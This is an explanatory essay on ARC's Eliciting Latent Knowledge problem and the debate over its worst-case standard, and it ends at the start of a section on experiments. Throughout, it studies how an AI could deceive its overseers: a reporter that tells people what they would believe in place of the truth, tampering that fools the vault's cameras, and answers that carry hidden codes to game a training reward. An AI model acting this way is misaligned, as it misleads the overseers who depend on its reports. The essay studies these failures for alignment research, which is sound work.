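# The Debate over ARC's Worst-Case Standard for Eliciting Latent Knowledge

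## The problem ARC posed and how it tests solutions

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. The problem is how to train an AI to answer truthfully when asked about facts that it has learned but its overseers cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group founded by Paul Christiano, posed it in December 2021. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) also set out a demanding test for proposed solutions. They reject a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, where "plausible" means only that the situation contradicts nothing known about the world. Other researchers soon disputed whether this rule is fair, whether it guides research well, and whether real training would fail in the way ARC feared.

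### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and a huge number of sensors and actuators, which nobody can operate well by hand, so the owners train an AI to run it. The AI's central part is a predictor, which takes in the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure looks for action sequences whose predicted videos that model rates highly.

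People can follow some of these plans step by step, but many will be too complicated, and people can judge those only by the predicted video. A plan that keeps the diamond safe can produce the same video as one that loses the diamond and feeds the camera a false picture. In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a retelling for lay readers on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The search procedure favours whatever looks good on camera, so it does not rule out such a plan. Extra cameras would help only until some plan fooled those too.

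But the predictor seems to have the missing information, because it could hardly predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the thief has left unless its computation reflected the tampering. ARC therefore adds a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answers are truthful, the owners don't need to understand how a plan works and can reject it if the answer is "no".

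The reporter needs training examples with reliable answers, and people can supply those only for simple situations. ARC's baseline strategy is to let a weak AI run the vault, so that human labellers can always tell what happened. The weak AI may try to tamper with the camera, but only in ways the labellers easily notice. The hope is that a reporter trained on these easy questions will also answer the hard ones truthfully.

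### Two reporters with the same score

To show how that hope could fail, Christiano and his co-authors assume that the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means the second depends on the first, and each variable has probabilities that specify that dependence.

A small Bayes net for the vault has three yes-or-no variables: theft, tampering, and whether the camera shows the diamond. Arrows run from the first two to the third. In this made-up example, theft has a probability of 10%, tampering has an independent probability of 1%, and the camera shows the diamond whenever there is no theft or there is tampering. An observer who sees the diamond on screen can reason backwards to the likely cause, which statisticians call inference. The diamond appears in 90.1% of all cases, made up of 90%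 with no theft and 0.1% (10% times 1%) with theft hidden by tampering. The chance of theft, given the picture, is therefore 0.1 divided by 90.1, or about 0.1%.

Now suppose the predictor's net is larger and includes the fact, unknown to any human, that an innocent-looking pattern of memory access corrupts the camera. For a plan with this pattern, the predictor assigns a 99% probability to tampering. It also infers that the plan lets a thief in, and assigns a 95% probability to theft. Even when the video shows the diamond, the net gives a 95% probability that the diamond is gone. A person who watches the same video and reads the same list of actions still puts that probability at 0.1%.

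Training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. A predictor might record what sits at every point in space, while a human has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "out of the country". The direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and picks the matching value. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, runs the human's inference on them, and gives the answer a person would reach.

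| Situation | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, diamond safe | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Training, clumsy theft | Obvious signs of theft | No | No |
| Later, theft behind undetectable tampering | The diamond | No | Yes |

The top and bottom rows match a pair of worlds in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, where the video is identical and only the direct translator's answer changes. In every training example, however, what a person would conclude is also what happened, so both reporters answer perfectly and have the same loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Mistakes by the labellers would give the direct translator a higher loss than the human simulator, because the simulator copies them and the translator contradicts them. ARC mostly leaves such mistakes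 aside because the problem remains even with perfect labels.

It is not obvious which reporter would result from gradient descent, the standard procedure that adjusts a model in small steps to lower its loss. ARC rejects the baseline simply because it might produce the human simulator. Researchers still use the same two terms. For example, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper about training language models under varying levels of oversight, uses them to explain ELK.

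### The builder and the breaker

The argument so far is one round of a game that ARC uses as its research method. A builder proposes training strategies, and a breaker describes cases in which they fail. In an earlier post, *My research methodology*, Christiano describes playing both parts alone, switching between inventing an algorithm and inventing a story of its failure. A round has five steps, shown here with the baseline strategy:

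1. The builder proposes a training strategy. (Train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence.)
2. The breaker proposes a test case. (The predictor and the humans use different Bayes nets.)
3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce in that case. (The direct translator.)
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. (The human simulator.)
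5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible.

In step 5, the builder can make the breaker fill in details until a contradiction appears, or argue that training would find the good reporter after all. They can also challenge the simplifications. For example, if the Bayes-net picture of human learning leaves out something important, the builder can demand a test case that includes it. If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to find a new test case. Otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy, though they often get a chance to revise the desired reporter first.

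Most of the game is played informally. Christiano and colleagues compare it to a mathematician's sketch of a proof, which is acceptable as long as the author could fill in the steps on request. The game can end with a strategy that nobody knows how to break, which would then be ready for experiments, or with a test case that defeats every strategy and casts doubt on whether ELK has a solution.

A merely poor answer does not win the round for the breaker. The model has to give a bad answer *despite knowing better*, and ARC breaks this down into three conditions:

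- **The model understands the question.** It is sufficient that the model can predict how people would answer nearly any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
- **The answer is unambiguously wrong.** The question should concern something concrete that people easily grasp, and the situation should be a clear instance of it.
- **The model knows that the answer is wrong.** The best evidence is a model that correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

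The breaker's counterexample must include an answer that is definitely false. The breaker can use a thief who swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, but not someone who replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one by one over many years, because that is a borderline case of robbery. ARC would also reject a counterexample about miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for disease, because the idea is too vague to make any answer definitely false. ARC calls this restricted problem "narrow" ELK.

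ARC has no formal definition of knowledge. It instead offers informal signs that a model knows a fact, for example that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact and that the model achieves a lower loss because of it. Whether the model knows the fact is ultimately a human judgement. ARC finds this unsatisfying but workable for now, because the failures it has found so far are clear-cut.

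### Better data and the breaker's replies

An obvious weakness of the baseline is that its labels come from people who see only the video and the actions, which is all that the human simulator uses. Labels from someone better informed might expose the human simulator's wrong answers, and the ELK report examines three ways to get such labels.

One strategy is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and then label the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a human could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that all is well. The operator knows this is wrong and labels the result correctly, so training penalises a reporter that imitates the observer.

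The breaker replies with a more capable human simulator that makes the best inference it can using human concepts, in effect imitating an observer who checks all one hundred flaws. It catches the operator's tricks whenever the predictor does, so no training example gives the direct translator an advantage. But it fails if the AI later exploits something outside human knowledge, such as an effect in transistors that corrupts memory under conditions that look harmless to people.

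The builder next proposes expanding human knowledge with AI assistants, which could run experiments, weigh arguments and explain their findings. The operator would then understand the world much better. These assistants might be untrustworthy, but ARC assumes for the sake of argument that techniques such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, keep them honest.

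This time the breaker replies that gradient descent and human science build up knowledge in different ways, and that either could need fewer resources to acquire a given piece of knowledge. ARC gives the example of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A successor that could also explain *why* a protein folds as it does might well take far more resources to train than one that only predicts. With limited resources, the assistants may never catch up with the predictor, and a reporter that simulates the best-informed humans would pass training and fail afterwards. A builder could defeat this reply by showing that people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. Christiano and his co-authors accept that as a legitimate move, but do not see how to make the argument.

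The remaining proposal, a speculative method called imitative generalisation, tries to give humans the efficiency of gradient descent. A computer searches for the change to the *human's* Bayes net that would let people, with AI help, make the best predictions. People then adopt the improved net and use it to operate the vault and label the results.

The breaker answers with ontology mismatch, in which the AI's model of the world is built from different concepts than the human's. The net that predicts best may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict the video very well and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room.

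An appendix to the ELK report makes this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. The predictor represents every individual cell. The imaginary humans see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain the changing counts in terms of objects that move, flicker or decay. Every such object corresponds to a definite pattern of cells, so a correct translation exists, although the humans do not have it. ARC doubts that real mismatches will be this tidy and worries more about messy internal concepts that people have no words for.

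They do see a way forward, because people who could inspect the finished net might recognise the right correspondence much faster than they could have discovered the net through science. But those people would still need a way to tell the right correspondence from a wrong one that fits the same labels, which is the original problem. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes this mapping between the AI's model and the human's as the core difficulty. ARC concluded that better data alone would not be enough and turned to regularisers, which are training penalties that favour one kind of solution among those that fit the data equally well.

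### What a solution has to deliver

ARC measures a proposed solution against an "unaligned benchmark", the AI that developers would train if they used no method for eliciting knowledge. The solution must supply a modified model and a way to train it. The new model must do the original task about as well as the benchmark and run in about the same time. It must also answer questions in natural language, and never give an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. Training it must take only a little more computation than training the benchmark, and ideally the extra computation grows more slowly than the computation needed to train the benchmark.

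ARC calls a method that stays within these limits competitive. In *My research methodology*, Christiano rules out uncompetitive proposals just as he rules out those that would produce a dangerously deceptive AI. The reasoning is that if the safe version costs much more or works much worse, someone will have a strong incentive to build the unsafe one. The breaker's reply to AI-assisted science also depends on these limits. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* grants that humans could eventually understand what the predictor knows, given enough time or AI assistance, but not within the limits.

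*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the honesty requirement more generally. It defines a solution as a training strategy that produces a capable agent which accurately reports its beliefs, including beliefs about things the developers never observe. Its example is an AI that reads weather reports and must say whether the sun was shining. The developers do not observe the sunshine, so their training feedback cannot directly reflect it.

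In early 2022, ARC invited the public to submit proposals for prizes. To win, a proposal had to survive every counterexample ARC had listed, so that the breaker would need to add something new to the test case to defeat it. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. It then published counterexamples to the main families of proposals, including the prize-winning ones.

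## What makes a story of failure count

A counterexample can defeat a training method only if it is plausible, so much of the dispute depends on what ARC means by that word. In *My research methodology*, Christiano explained his use of it with a story much like the SmartVault's, in which an AI hacks the cameras to show people a pleasing fiction. He thought this was likely to happen eventually, though far from certain. But the story contradicted nothing he knew about the world, and that was enough for him to look for a better method.

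### Looking for a contradiction

Christiano tests a story by adding details and checking whether it still makes sense, since each new detail could contradict the rest of the story or the known facts. For example, an AI asked to design a computing cluster might choose configuration files that open security holes nobody understands, or send an innocent-looking email that brings in an outside attacker. Either could corrupt the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance.

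His most exotic example is a story of how imitative generalisation, the search for a model of the world that people can adopt to predict the data, could fail. In the story, an AI models the world as atoms and predicts everything else, including human behaviour, by simulating them. It can read the data directly from the simulation, for example by finding the bits stored on a simulated computer, so it never has to learn how atoms relate to diamonds or burglars.

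To predict the same data, people need the low-level facts, L. They would also like further facts, H, that connect L to the things they care about. The method favours models that have a high prior probability (how plausible the model seems before anyone looks at the data) and give the data a high probability. Adding H does not improve the predictions, so P(data | L, H) = P(data | L). But it can only lower the prior, because P(L, H) = P(L) × P(H | L), which is never more than P(L). If people gave H a chance of 1 in 1,000 given L, leaving it out would make the prior a thousand times higher. The search would then drop H, which people need to tell whether someone has hacked the camera.

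Christiano found a contradiction in this story. A computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a physical world that includes the computer itself. The story was easy to repair. The AI must model some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, but its model could still be lower-level than anything people are used to, or simply alien to them, so the same difficulty returns. Christiano therefore kept the story and went back to improving or replacing the method.

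One reader asked why people wouldn't just notice that they had learned nothing from the model about the things they care about, and make the AI search again. Christiano's discussion of an earlier method suggests an answer. If people refuse to use a model because they can't interpret it, the method is no longer competitive.

Researchers can also reject a story of failure because it conflicts with an assumption they have decided to rely on. Christiano gives the example of the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that people with aligned AI can copy any strategy an unaligned AI might use to gain influence. If he needs such an assumption to make alignment possible, he states it and rejects the stories that violate it. Another reader asked whether a builder could assume that a particular failure, though possible in theory, was very unlikely. Allowing that would make the test depend on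 likelihood, which it was meant to exclude.

### How low the bar is

In the comments on *My research methodology*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked how Christiano could tell when a story was compelling enough to justify looking for a new algorithm. Christiano replied that a story is "basically plausible until proven implausible", and that his bar was therefore pretty low.

Shah then offered a story of failure that seemed to count against any method. Researchers train a model but fail to consider some circumstance. The model learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they did consider. When the one they missed occurs, the model does something unsafe.

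Christiano said he starts from roughly this story, then asks what about the rule and the circumstance leads the AI to kill people. He considers a story plausible only if there is a plausible way to fill in *all* the details. Nobody can specify a billion parameters, so he asks for more detail a limited number of times and then accepts the story. He agreed with Shah that this takes discretion, and Shah said he could not yet reproduce Christiano's intuitions. The need for discretion is a small problem when one researcher plays both builder and breaker, but a larger one when a research group uses the test to judge other people's ideas.

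Another commenter tried to locate the standard on a scale of five grades, according to when researchers are satisfied with a method:

1. **Naive alignment:** They can tell a story about how it works.
2. **Typical-case alignment:** They have tried hard to think of ways it could fail, and failure does not seem the most likely outcome.
3. **Worst-case alignment:** They have tried hard and can't think of a plausible failure.
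4. **Ordinary paranoia:** They can't think of a failure that is logically and physically possible.
5. **Security mindset:** They can also write down an argument that the method will not fail, using concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

The commenter classed Christiano's approach as worst-case alignment, but pointed out that it would become ordinary paranoia under a loose reading of "plausible" and typical-case alignment under a strict one. Christiano did not think worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia were very different, and saw no need for a firm line between them. In his view, the most plausible remaining failure could become less plausible over time, until it was obviously not worth worrying about. He saw the security mindset as a later stage of the same work, when researchers who had long failed to find a story of failure could try to argue that none exists.

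### Far-fetched stories

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes the Bayes net as one test case that makes its counterexamples precise, and says it also considers others, such as an AI that makes deductions from premises generated by a neural network. Critics could object that these test cases are unrealistic. Nobody has shown that people or neural networks reason with Bayes nets, but ARC does not rely on that claim.

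In *My research methodology*, Christiano concedes that real networks would not learn anything so simple, and he excludes stories in which the model is too weak to speak a natural language or roughly understand what people want. But he doubts that a method that fails for simple kinds of thinking would work for complicated ones. Powerful models will probably take steps that resemble logical deduction or Bayesian updating, and he had not seen any alignment method that works *because* a model is complex. A bigger, messier model is more likely to have a given desirable property in some part, such as a neuron whose behaviour is easy to understand, but less likely to have it in every part.

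The strength of this argument depends on what people need from the method. ARC requires every answer to be honest, so a method could fail because of one untranslatable part of the model. An owner who only wants to know whether the diamond is gone might need just one readable part, and by Christiano's own reasoning a messy model is more likely to have one.

The ELK report also acknowledges that messiness could change when a method fails, in a footnote that a reader quoted under the Alignment Research Center's contest announcement. As a caricature, it describes a method that works until the predictor's Bayes net has a billion parameters, but works for a realistic, messy AI until it has a trillion. That factor of a thousand could matter a great deal to a developer, but the method fails the worst-case standard either way.

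ARC's stories about tampering can seem even stranger. ARC routinely assumes that some tampering can never be exposed afterwards, for example because the AI has connected the camera and actuators to a convincing simulation instead of the world. This matters for proposals that rely on better evidence, such as one to train a model to predict what any sensor would show, given its description, so that people could consult many hypothetical sensors.

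In a post giving counterexamples to outside proposals, the Alignment Research Center imagined tiny machines that take apart the objects in the room and replace them with replicas. If somebody cracked an egg, the machines would simulate the sound and quickly make a yolk. ARC held that the builder had to show this was impossible.

One award recipient disputed the verdict in the comments under the Alignment Research Center's contest announcement. They argued that some tiny sensor would detect the machines before all of them were active, and that people could work out in advance nearly every kind of sensor that matters. They said ARC should give a specific example if it believed in harm that no small set of futuristic sensors could detect.

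This demand is reasonable, since a plausible story is supposed to be one whose details somebody could fill in. But if neither side can supply the details, the builder loses. Christiano accepts that his stories will feel odd, because he thinks it is extremely hard to make one both completely concrete and realistic. Extreme cases also let him reason about a method without knowing what real networks learn.

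ARC might also seem able to reject almost any proposal on the ground that it would put developers at a competitive disadvantage. Under ARC's contest post, one commenter suggested rewarding the AI during training for having an internal structure that people can easily interpret. ARC's researchers replied that the best predictor might be one that nobody can interpret, so a developer who insisted on interpretability could fall behind. The commenter asked why this objection would not defeat every proposal, since they all push training away from the human simulator, which needs fewer resources.

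ARC answered that training the reporter might cost 10% as much as training the predictor, so a method that doubles the reporter's cost adds only another 10%. Changing how the *predictor* thinks, however, could deprive it of concepts that make its reasoning much more efficient. ARC also allowed that the suggestion might work if the people inspecting the model were good enough at it. But if the plan relies on them thinking of something clever, the breaker can suppose that they don't. This is harsh but fair, because a plan that depends on a future discovery doesn't yet specify a training method.

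### Stories instead of proofs

Other doubts concern whether the test is strict enough. In theoretical computer science, a worst case is usually a definite object, such as a particular graph on which an algorithm runs slowly. Christiano admits in *My research methodology* that a theorist can specify every point and link in a graph, but nobody can fully specify a story about the world. He compares his method to early cryptography, in which researchers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret. They only gradually arrived at exact definitions such as semantic security, which roughly means that an encrypted message gives an eavesdropper no useful information about its contents.

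Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, asked why this comparison did not make Christiano more pessimistic. Dai asked whether Christiano would require "alignment proofs" before letting an AI become potentially superintelligent, and what he would do if nobody could be confident in the definitions and assumptions behind them.

Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe attacks on practical systems easily, and that people mostly neglect these attacks because security is not a priority. He expected he could soon describe an attack on almost any real system with supposedly provable security that the proof did not rule out. He also doubted the analogy between security and alignment, because alignment seems to be more about not creating an adversary. But he said he might change his mind if he saw concrete cases in which experts' analyses had failed in subtle and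 surprising ways.

His reply explains why real systems are less secure than theorists would like, but it is less reassuring about alignment. If a mature field's proofs leave out attacks that an outsider can find, then a young field's failure to think of a bad story is weak evidence that none exists. At best, Christiano expects convincing arguments, some years in which people look for a plausible failure and don't find one, and experiments under conditions as unfavourable as possible. He doesn't expect a proof of safety. One reader observed that Christiano's goal was a method for which people can't *think of* a failure, which is different from a method that has none. Christiano thought the distinction would matter only once someone had such a method, which seemed a long way off.

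The test may also be too lenient. A counterexample must show a method giving an unambiguously wrong answer, so a method can pass even if it doesn't help with questions that people have not settled. For example, it is often unclear whether someone was persuaded or manipulated, and an AI's owners might care more about that than about a diamond. The restriction protects builders from unfair counterexamples, but a solution to narrow ELK could leave important questions unanswered.

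Even the diamond question depends on a shared understanding. A comment under the Alignment Research Center's contest announcement imagines two worlds. In one, people take "Is there a diamond in the room?" literally. In the other, they take it to mean "Do I believe there is a diamond in the room?" If people in neither world can construct a situation in which the two meanings call for different answers, both groups will produce the same training data, even though the first would want the direct translator and the second the human simulator. This does not make ARC's question ambiguous, since few people would hesitate over which meaning they intend, but the AI cannot determine the intended meaning from the labels alone.

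### The prize contest

The 2022 contest put outsiders in the builder's role. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a post encouraging people to enter, described the task as a single "move and counter-move" in a game, which is much easier than solving an open research problem.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) listed the features of the world that had defeated earlier strategies. An entry had to work in a world with all of them at once, or show that some were impossible or inconsistent with each other. In such a world, the correct translation can be arbitrarily complex, the human simulator can take far less computation to run, and the model may predict what people will wrongly believe before it works out the truth. If ARC posted a new counterexample in the comments, later entries had to survive it too. ARC offered a top prize of $50,000 for an idea that was new to it and either seemed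 sufficiently promising or took a new idea to break. It warned that it would award prizes at its discretion and that the rules "aren't fully precise".

When two worlds produce the same video, only the direct translator can answer differently in each. One group of entries therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

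In its *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center gives a counterexample to this idea, a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed (a number that determines an apparently random choice). The reporter works out how likely a person would consider each possible situation after seeing the video, then uses the seed to pick one. In the small Bayes net described earlier, it would answer "stolen" in about one in 900 cases where the diamond is on screen, and more often when people are less certain. Its answers vary with the predictor's state, as the reward requires, but have nothing to do with where the diamond is. If the human simulator needs much less computation than the direct translator, this randomised version also needs less. ARC had already listed the counterexample, so it gave the best entries proposing this idea honourable mentions of $1,000 instead of prizes.

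Some entrants in ARC's contest proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers help another AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, because random answers would be of little help. ARC replied that the reporter could hide a code in the wording of its answers, and gave only honourable mentions to entries that this strategy could defeat. Other entrants restricted the wording and required the answers to be consistent with each other. To defeat these proposals, ARC had to assume that the reporter could efficiently encode information in its choice of an imaginary world, for instance in what it says is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC considered this "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption about the world" and awarded these entries prizes.

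ARC therefore treated some stories of failure as more plausible than others in judging the entries, but a single story was still enough to defeat an entry. Some other prize-winning entries tried to compress the predictor's state so that it could answer questions without revealing what a human would believe. ARC listed these as defeated, though it was not sure that its counterexample was computationally feasible.

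The first round of judging covered 30 proposals from 25 people, and eight of them shared $70,000, according to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. The final prize total was $274,000, including awards for 24 honourable mentions. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. ARC said that most entries explored approaches it had also considered. It acknowledged "many fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and said it did not have time to correct its mistakes.

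A pseudonymous critic, throwaway8238, argued that nobody could make progress on ELK without explicitly relaxing some of its assumptions, and that most of the families of proposals in ARC's results could be understood as doing so. To make the point, the critic reduced the problem to two true-or-false facts, one secret and one that people can observe. Another commenter replied that this left no structure for an AI to learn. In the original problem, people can understand simple sequences of events, and a method might extrapolate from those to complex ones. The reply is convincing, because the reduced version is impossible only because it leaves out the simple cases that every proposal depends on.

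## Which reporter ordinary training would produce

ARC rejects a training method if it could produce a human simulator, but developers would also want to know how likely that is. The likelihood depends mostly on what the training rewards and how complicated a faithful translation would be.

### How training chooses

In the pseudocode of Christiano and colleagues, training looks for the reporter that makes this total as small as possible:

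> loss on the labelled questions + λ × penalty

The penalty is a regulariser, such as the reporter's size or running time, and λ (lambda) sets the penalty's weight. If every label is right, both reporters have the same loss on the labels, so the one with the lower penalty has the lower total loss, however small λ is. Gradient descent also has biases of its own, so the choice isn't neutral even without the penalty. For example, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites evidence that neural networks learn simple functions before complicated ones.

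In an invented example, the penalty is the number of bits it takes to describe the reporter. The human simulator contains a model of human reasoning, which takes 1,000,000 bits whatever the predictor looks like. The direct translator contains a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, which takes 0.1 bits for each node (variable) in the predictor's Bayes net.

| Nodes in the predictor | Human simulator | Direct translator | Lower penalty |
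|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000,000 bits | 100,000 bits | Direct translator |
| 10 million | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | Tie |
| 100 million | 1,000,000 bits | 10,000,000 bits | Human simulator |

With a million nodes and λ = 1, the translator wins by 900,000 bits. If the labellers make 100 mistakes, each adds 5 bits to the translator's loss, because it gave the wrong label a probability of only 1 in 32. The simulator predicts the mistakes, so they add nothing to its loss. The translator still wins when λ is 1. But when λ is 0.0001, its advantage in size counts for only 90 bits, less than the 500 bits the mistakes add to its loss, so training picks the simulator.

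Developers could raise λ to help the translator, but too high a value would favour a reporter that always answers "yes", which takes almost no bits to describe. With λ = 1 and the same loss of 5 bits per wrong answer, that reporter would beat the translator unless it got more than about 20,000 of the labelled questions wrong. When the predictor has 100 million nodes, no value of λ helps the translator, because the penalty then favours the simulator.

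### Wrong labels

Only predictable labelling mistakes favour the simulator, since neither reporter can predict random ones. Some researchers nevertheless consider label errors the main obstacle. Christiano and colleagues cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who expected that for a sufficiently powerful AI, the best fit to the labels would always be a model of the person giving them.

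ARC is more optimistic. It suggests penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better, so that arbitrary choices of wording don't count as errors. An AI critic could point out how a label might be wrong, and people could leave doubtful cases unlabelled. Developers could also search for the few examples that most affect the reporter's behaviour in confusing situations, then recheck or discard them.

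The error rate developers can tolerate also depends on how many labels they need. If 10,000 examples are enough to train the direct translator, any rate well below 1 in 10,000 is acceptable, but if they need a billion examples and no errors, the rate has to be about one in a billion. ARC thought even this might be achievable with enough care, but that seems optimistic for questions about subtle tampering, where people may be confident and wrong. ARC's stronger argument is that errors are a secondary problem, because a penalty that reliably favoured the translator when the labels were perfect would also do so with a small number of mistakes.

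### Penalties and the breaker's replies

ARC first considers a penalty on complexity, which the breaker defeats with a very large predictor, as in the invented example. In ARC's version of the Game of Life, the translator must store every cell in the pattern that makes up an object, so the translator grows in proportion to the pattern, while the human's rules for how objects behave grow more slowly. ARC concedes that a similar story about layers of physics is not very realistic, and that the physical world has only finite complexity.

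The simulator might require less additional modelling than it appears to. A predictor that forecasts videos of people already needs a model of human behaviour, and the reporter could reuse it. ARC set this possibility aside because training can produce the simulator even when it has to model people by itself.

Holden Karnofsky, one of the prize winners in ARC's contest, argued in the translator's favour that a human helped by AI is also harder to simulate. Suppose, in the invented example, that simulating the AI help adds 0.05 bits per predictor node to the simulator. The translator and the simulator are then the same size at 20 million nodes instead of 10 million. If it adds 0.1 bits or more per node, the translator is always smaller. But if the assistants fall far behind the predictor, as in the breaker's reply to AI-assisted science, the number of bits needed to simulate them would grow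 too slowly to matter.

A penalty on computation time looks more promising. The human simulator has to infer the causes of what the video shows even to answer one question, whereas the direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already computed. A larger predictor computes more of them, so the direct translator's advantage might last as models grow.

The breaker replies that the training questions might not require difficult reasoning. If a fixed amount of computation is enough to simulate the human's answers, a translator that has to consult many of a predictor's 10 trillion nodes will be slower than the simulator. Harder questions don't necessarily fix this, because some, such as one about an encrypted message, could be too hard for both reporters. The builder would need questions that require a lot of computation from the simulator but whose answers the predictor has already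 computed. ARC couldn't rule out such a data set, and wrote that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than the earlier ones.

The builder can also penalise a reporter for relying on variables that the predictor computes late. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen that later rips. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the rip will show on camera.

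To defeat this penalty, the breaker changes the order of events. A thief first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. The predictor can now predict what people will believe before it can predict whether the theft will happen. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it establishes that *either* the diamond will be safe *or* people will think so. Training may produce a reporter that uses this shortcut if the shortcut ever helps during training.

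ARC also considered penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. A reporter that translates what the predictor knows should work only with that predictor, much as a dictionary is useful for only one language. The human simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents them in the same way. The breaker responds with a human simulator that checks whether it has the expected predictor and gives nonsense answers if it doesn't. This check needs few extra bits if the predictor is simple to describe, like a simulation with a few physical laws and a huge number of atoms.

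A more elaborate idea is to look for odd patterns across many answers. In ARC's example, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a thief and a 1% chance of hiding the theft by tampering. An innocent-looking action raises the chance of tampering to 49%. The predictor has learned this, but people haven't. When the vault takes this action, the camera shows the diamond about half the time. The human simulator treats a successful defence and tampering as equally likely explanations for that picture, so overall it gives each a probability of about 25%. It almost never reports both, since either one is enough to explain the picture. The direct translator reports a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance of a successful defence, and treats them as independent.

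Developers could therefore penalise the simulator's unnatural pattern, in which one event makes the other much less likely. A cheating reporter would have to adjust its answers to hide the pattern, which requires knowing where people's expectations are wrong. The breaker suggests that the reporter could learn this from a model only twice the size of the human's, even if the predictor is a trillion times larger. ARC called its own argument here "very far from watertight", and thought some consistency check might give the direct translator a large computational advantage.

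Contest entrants proposed further penalties. Sam Marks, for example, suggested requiring that small changes in the world produce small changes in the reporter's answers. If a series of thieves put up a fake screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, eventually one would be too fast for the camera. The direct translator would keep reporting the theft, while the human simulator would suddenly switch to "the diamond is safe". In its write-up of the prizes, ARC replied that nearby internal states need not represent similar worlds. If a predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, for instance, inserting "not" changes its internal state only slightly but reverses the meaning.

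Training may produce a reporter that mixes translation and imitation. While discussing attempts to compress the predictor's state, ARC said it expected the best compressor in practice to use something like translation in some places and something more like imitation in others. Such a reporter could be useful, but its owner would need to know which answers to trust.

### Whether a simple translation exists

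Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their baseline strategy might work, because translating what the predictor already understands might be "the most natural way to answer questions".

In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021), the alignment researcher John Wentworth offered a more general reason for hope. According to his hypothesis, the physical world contains systems whose effects on distant things depend on only a small summary of their details. Someone across the room might need to know a diamond's position and size, for example, but not the arrangement of its atoms. If the hypothesis is true, human concepts refer to these systems, and many kinds of AI will learn the same concepts. The translator's dictionary could then have a short entry for "diamond", however many other variables the predictor had.

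*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that guarantee a translation between two agents who make the same predictions but use different internal variables. Roughly, separate parts of what the agents observe must each reveal the concept's value, and once that value is known, no part can provide further information about the others. The September 2025 version notes that no concept meets these conditions for some sets of observations, even approximately.

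This guarantee probably doesn't cover the SmartVault. Two cameras might each show whether the diamond *appears* to be there, so that concept would translate. But if a thief has fooled both cameras, neither shows whether the diamond really is there. The people and the predictor also make different predictions, because only the predictor has learned which actions corrupt the camera.

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed this line of research in *Natural Abstractions* and criticised its progress, methods and relevance to alignment. They also separated the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical description of those abstractions. The distinction matters because AIs and people could share concepts even if the mathematics is wrong.

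A commenter called Salutator objected that a clean translator might not exist. ARC raised a similar possibility against contest entries that let the reporter read only a few fixed parts of the predictor. A predictor might keep a list of claims in an internal language, and where it stores a fact about the diamond might depend on which other facts it recorded first.

If the predictor's state had no translation, ARC could hardly say that the predictor *knows* the diamond is gone, so a wrong answer would not count as a counterexample. A milder form of Salutator's objection is more troubling: a correct translation exists, but it is so long and irregular that training produces the human simulator instead.

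### Recent experiments

A direct test of ARC's worry needs a model that knows something its supervisors can't check. But the experimenters must know the answer to score the result, so they usually take answers they already have and keep them out of the training data.

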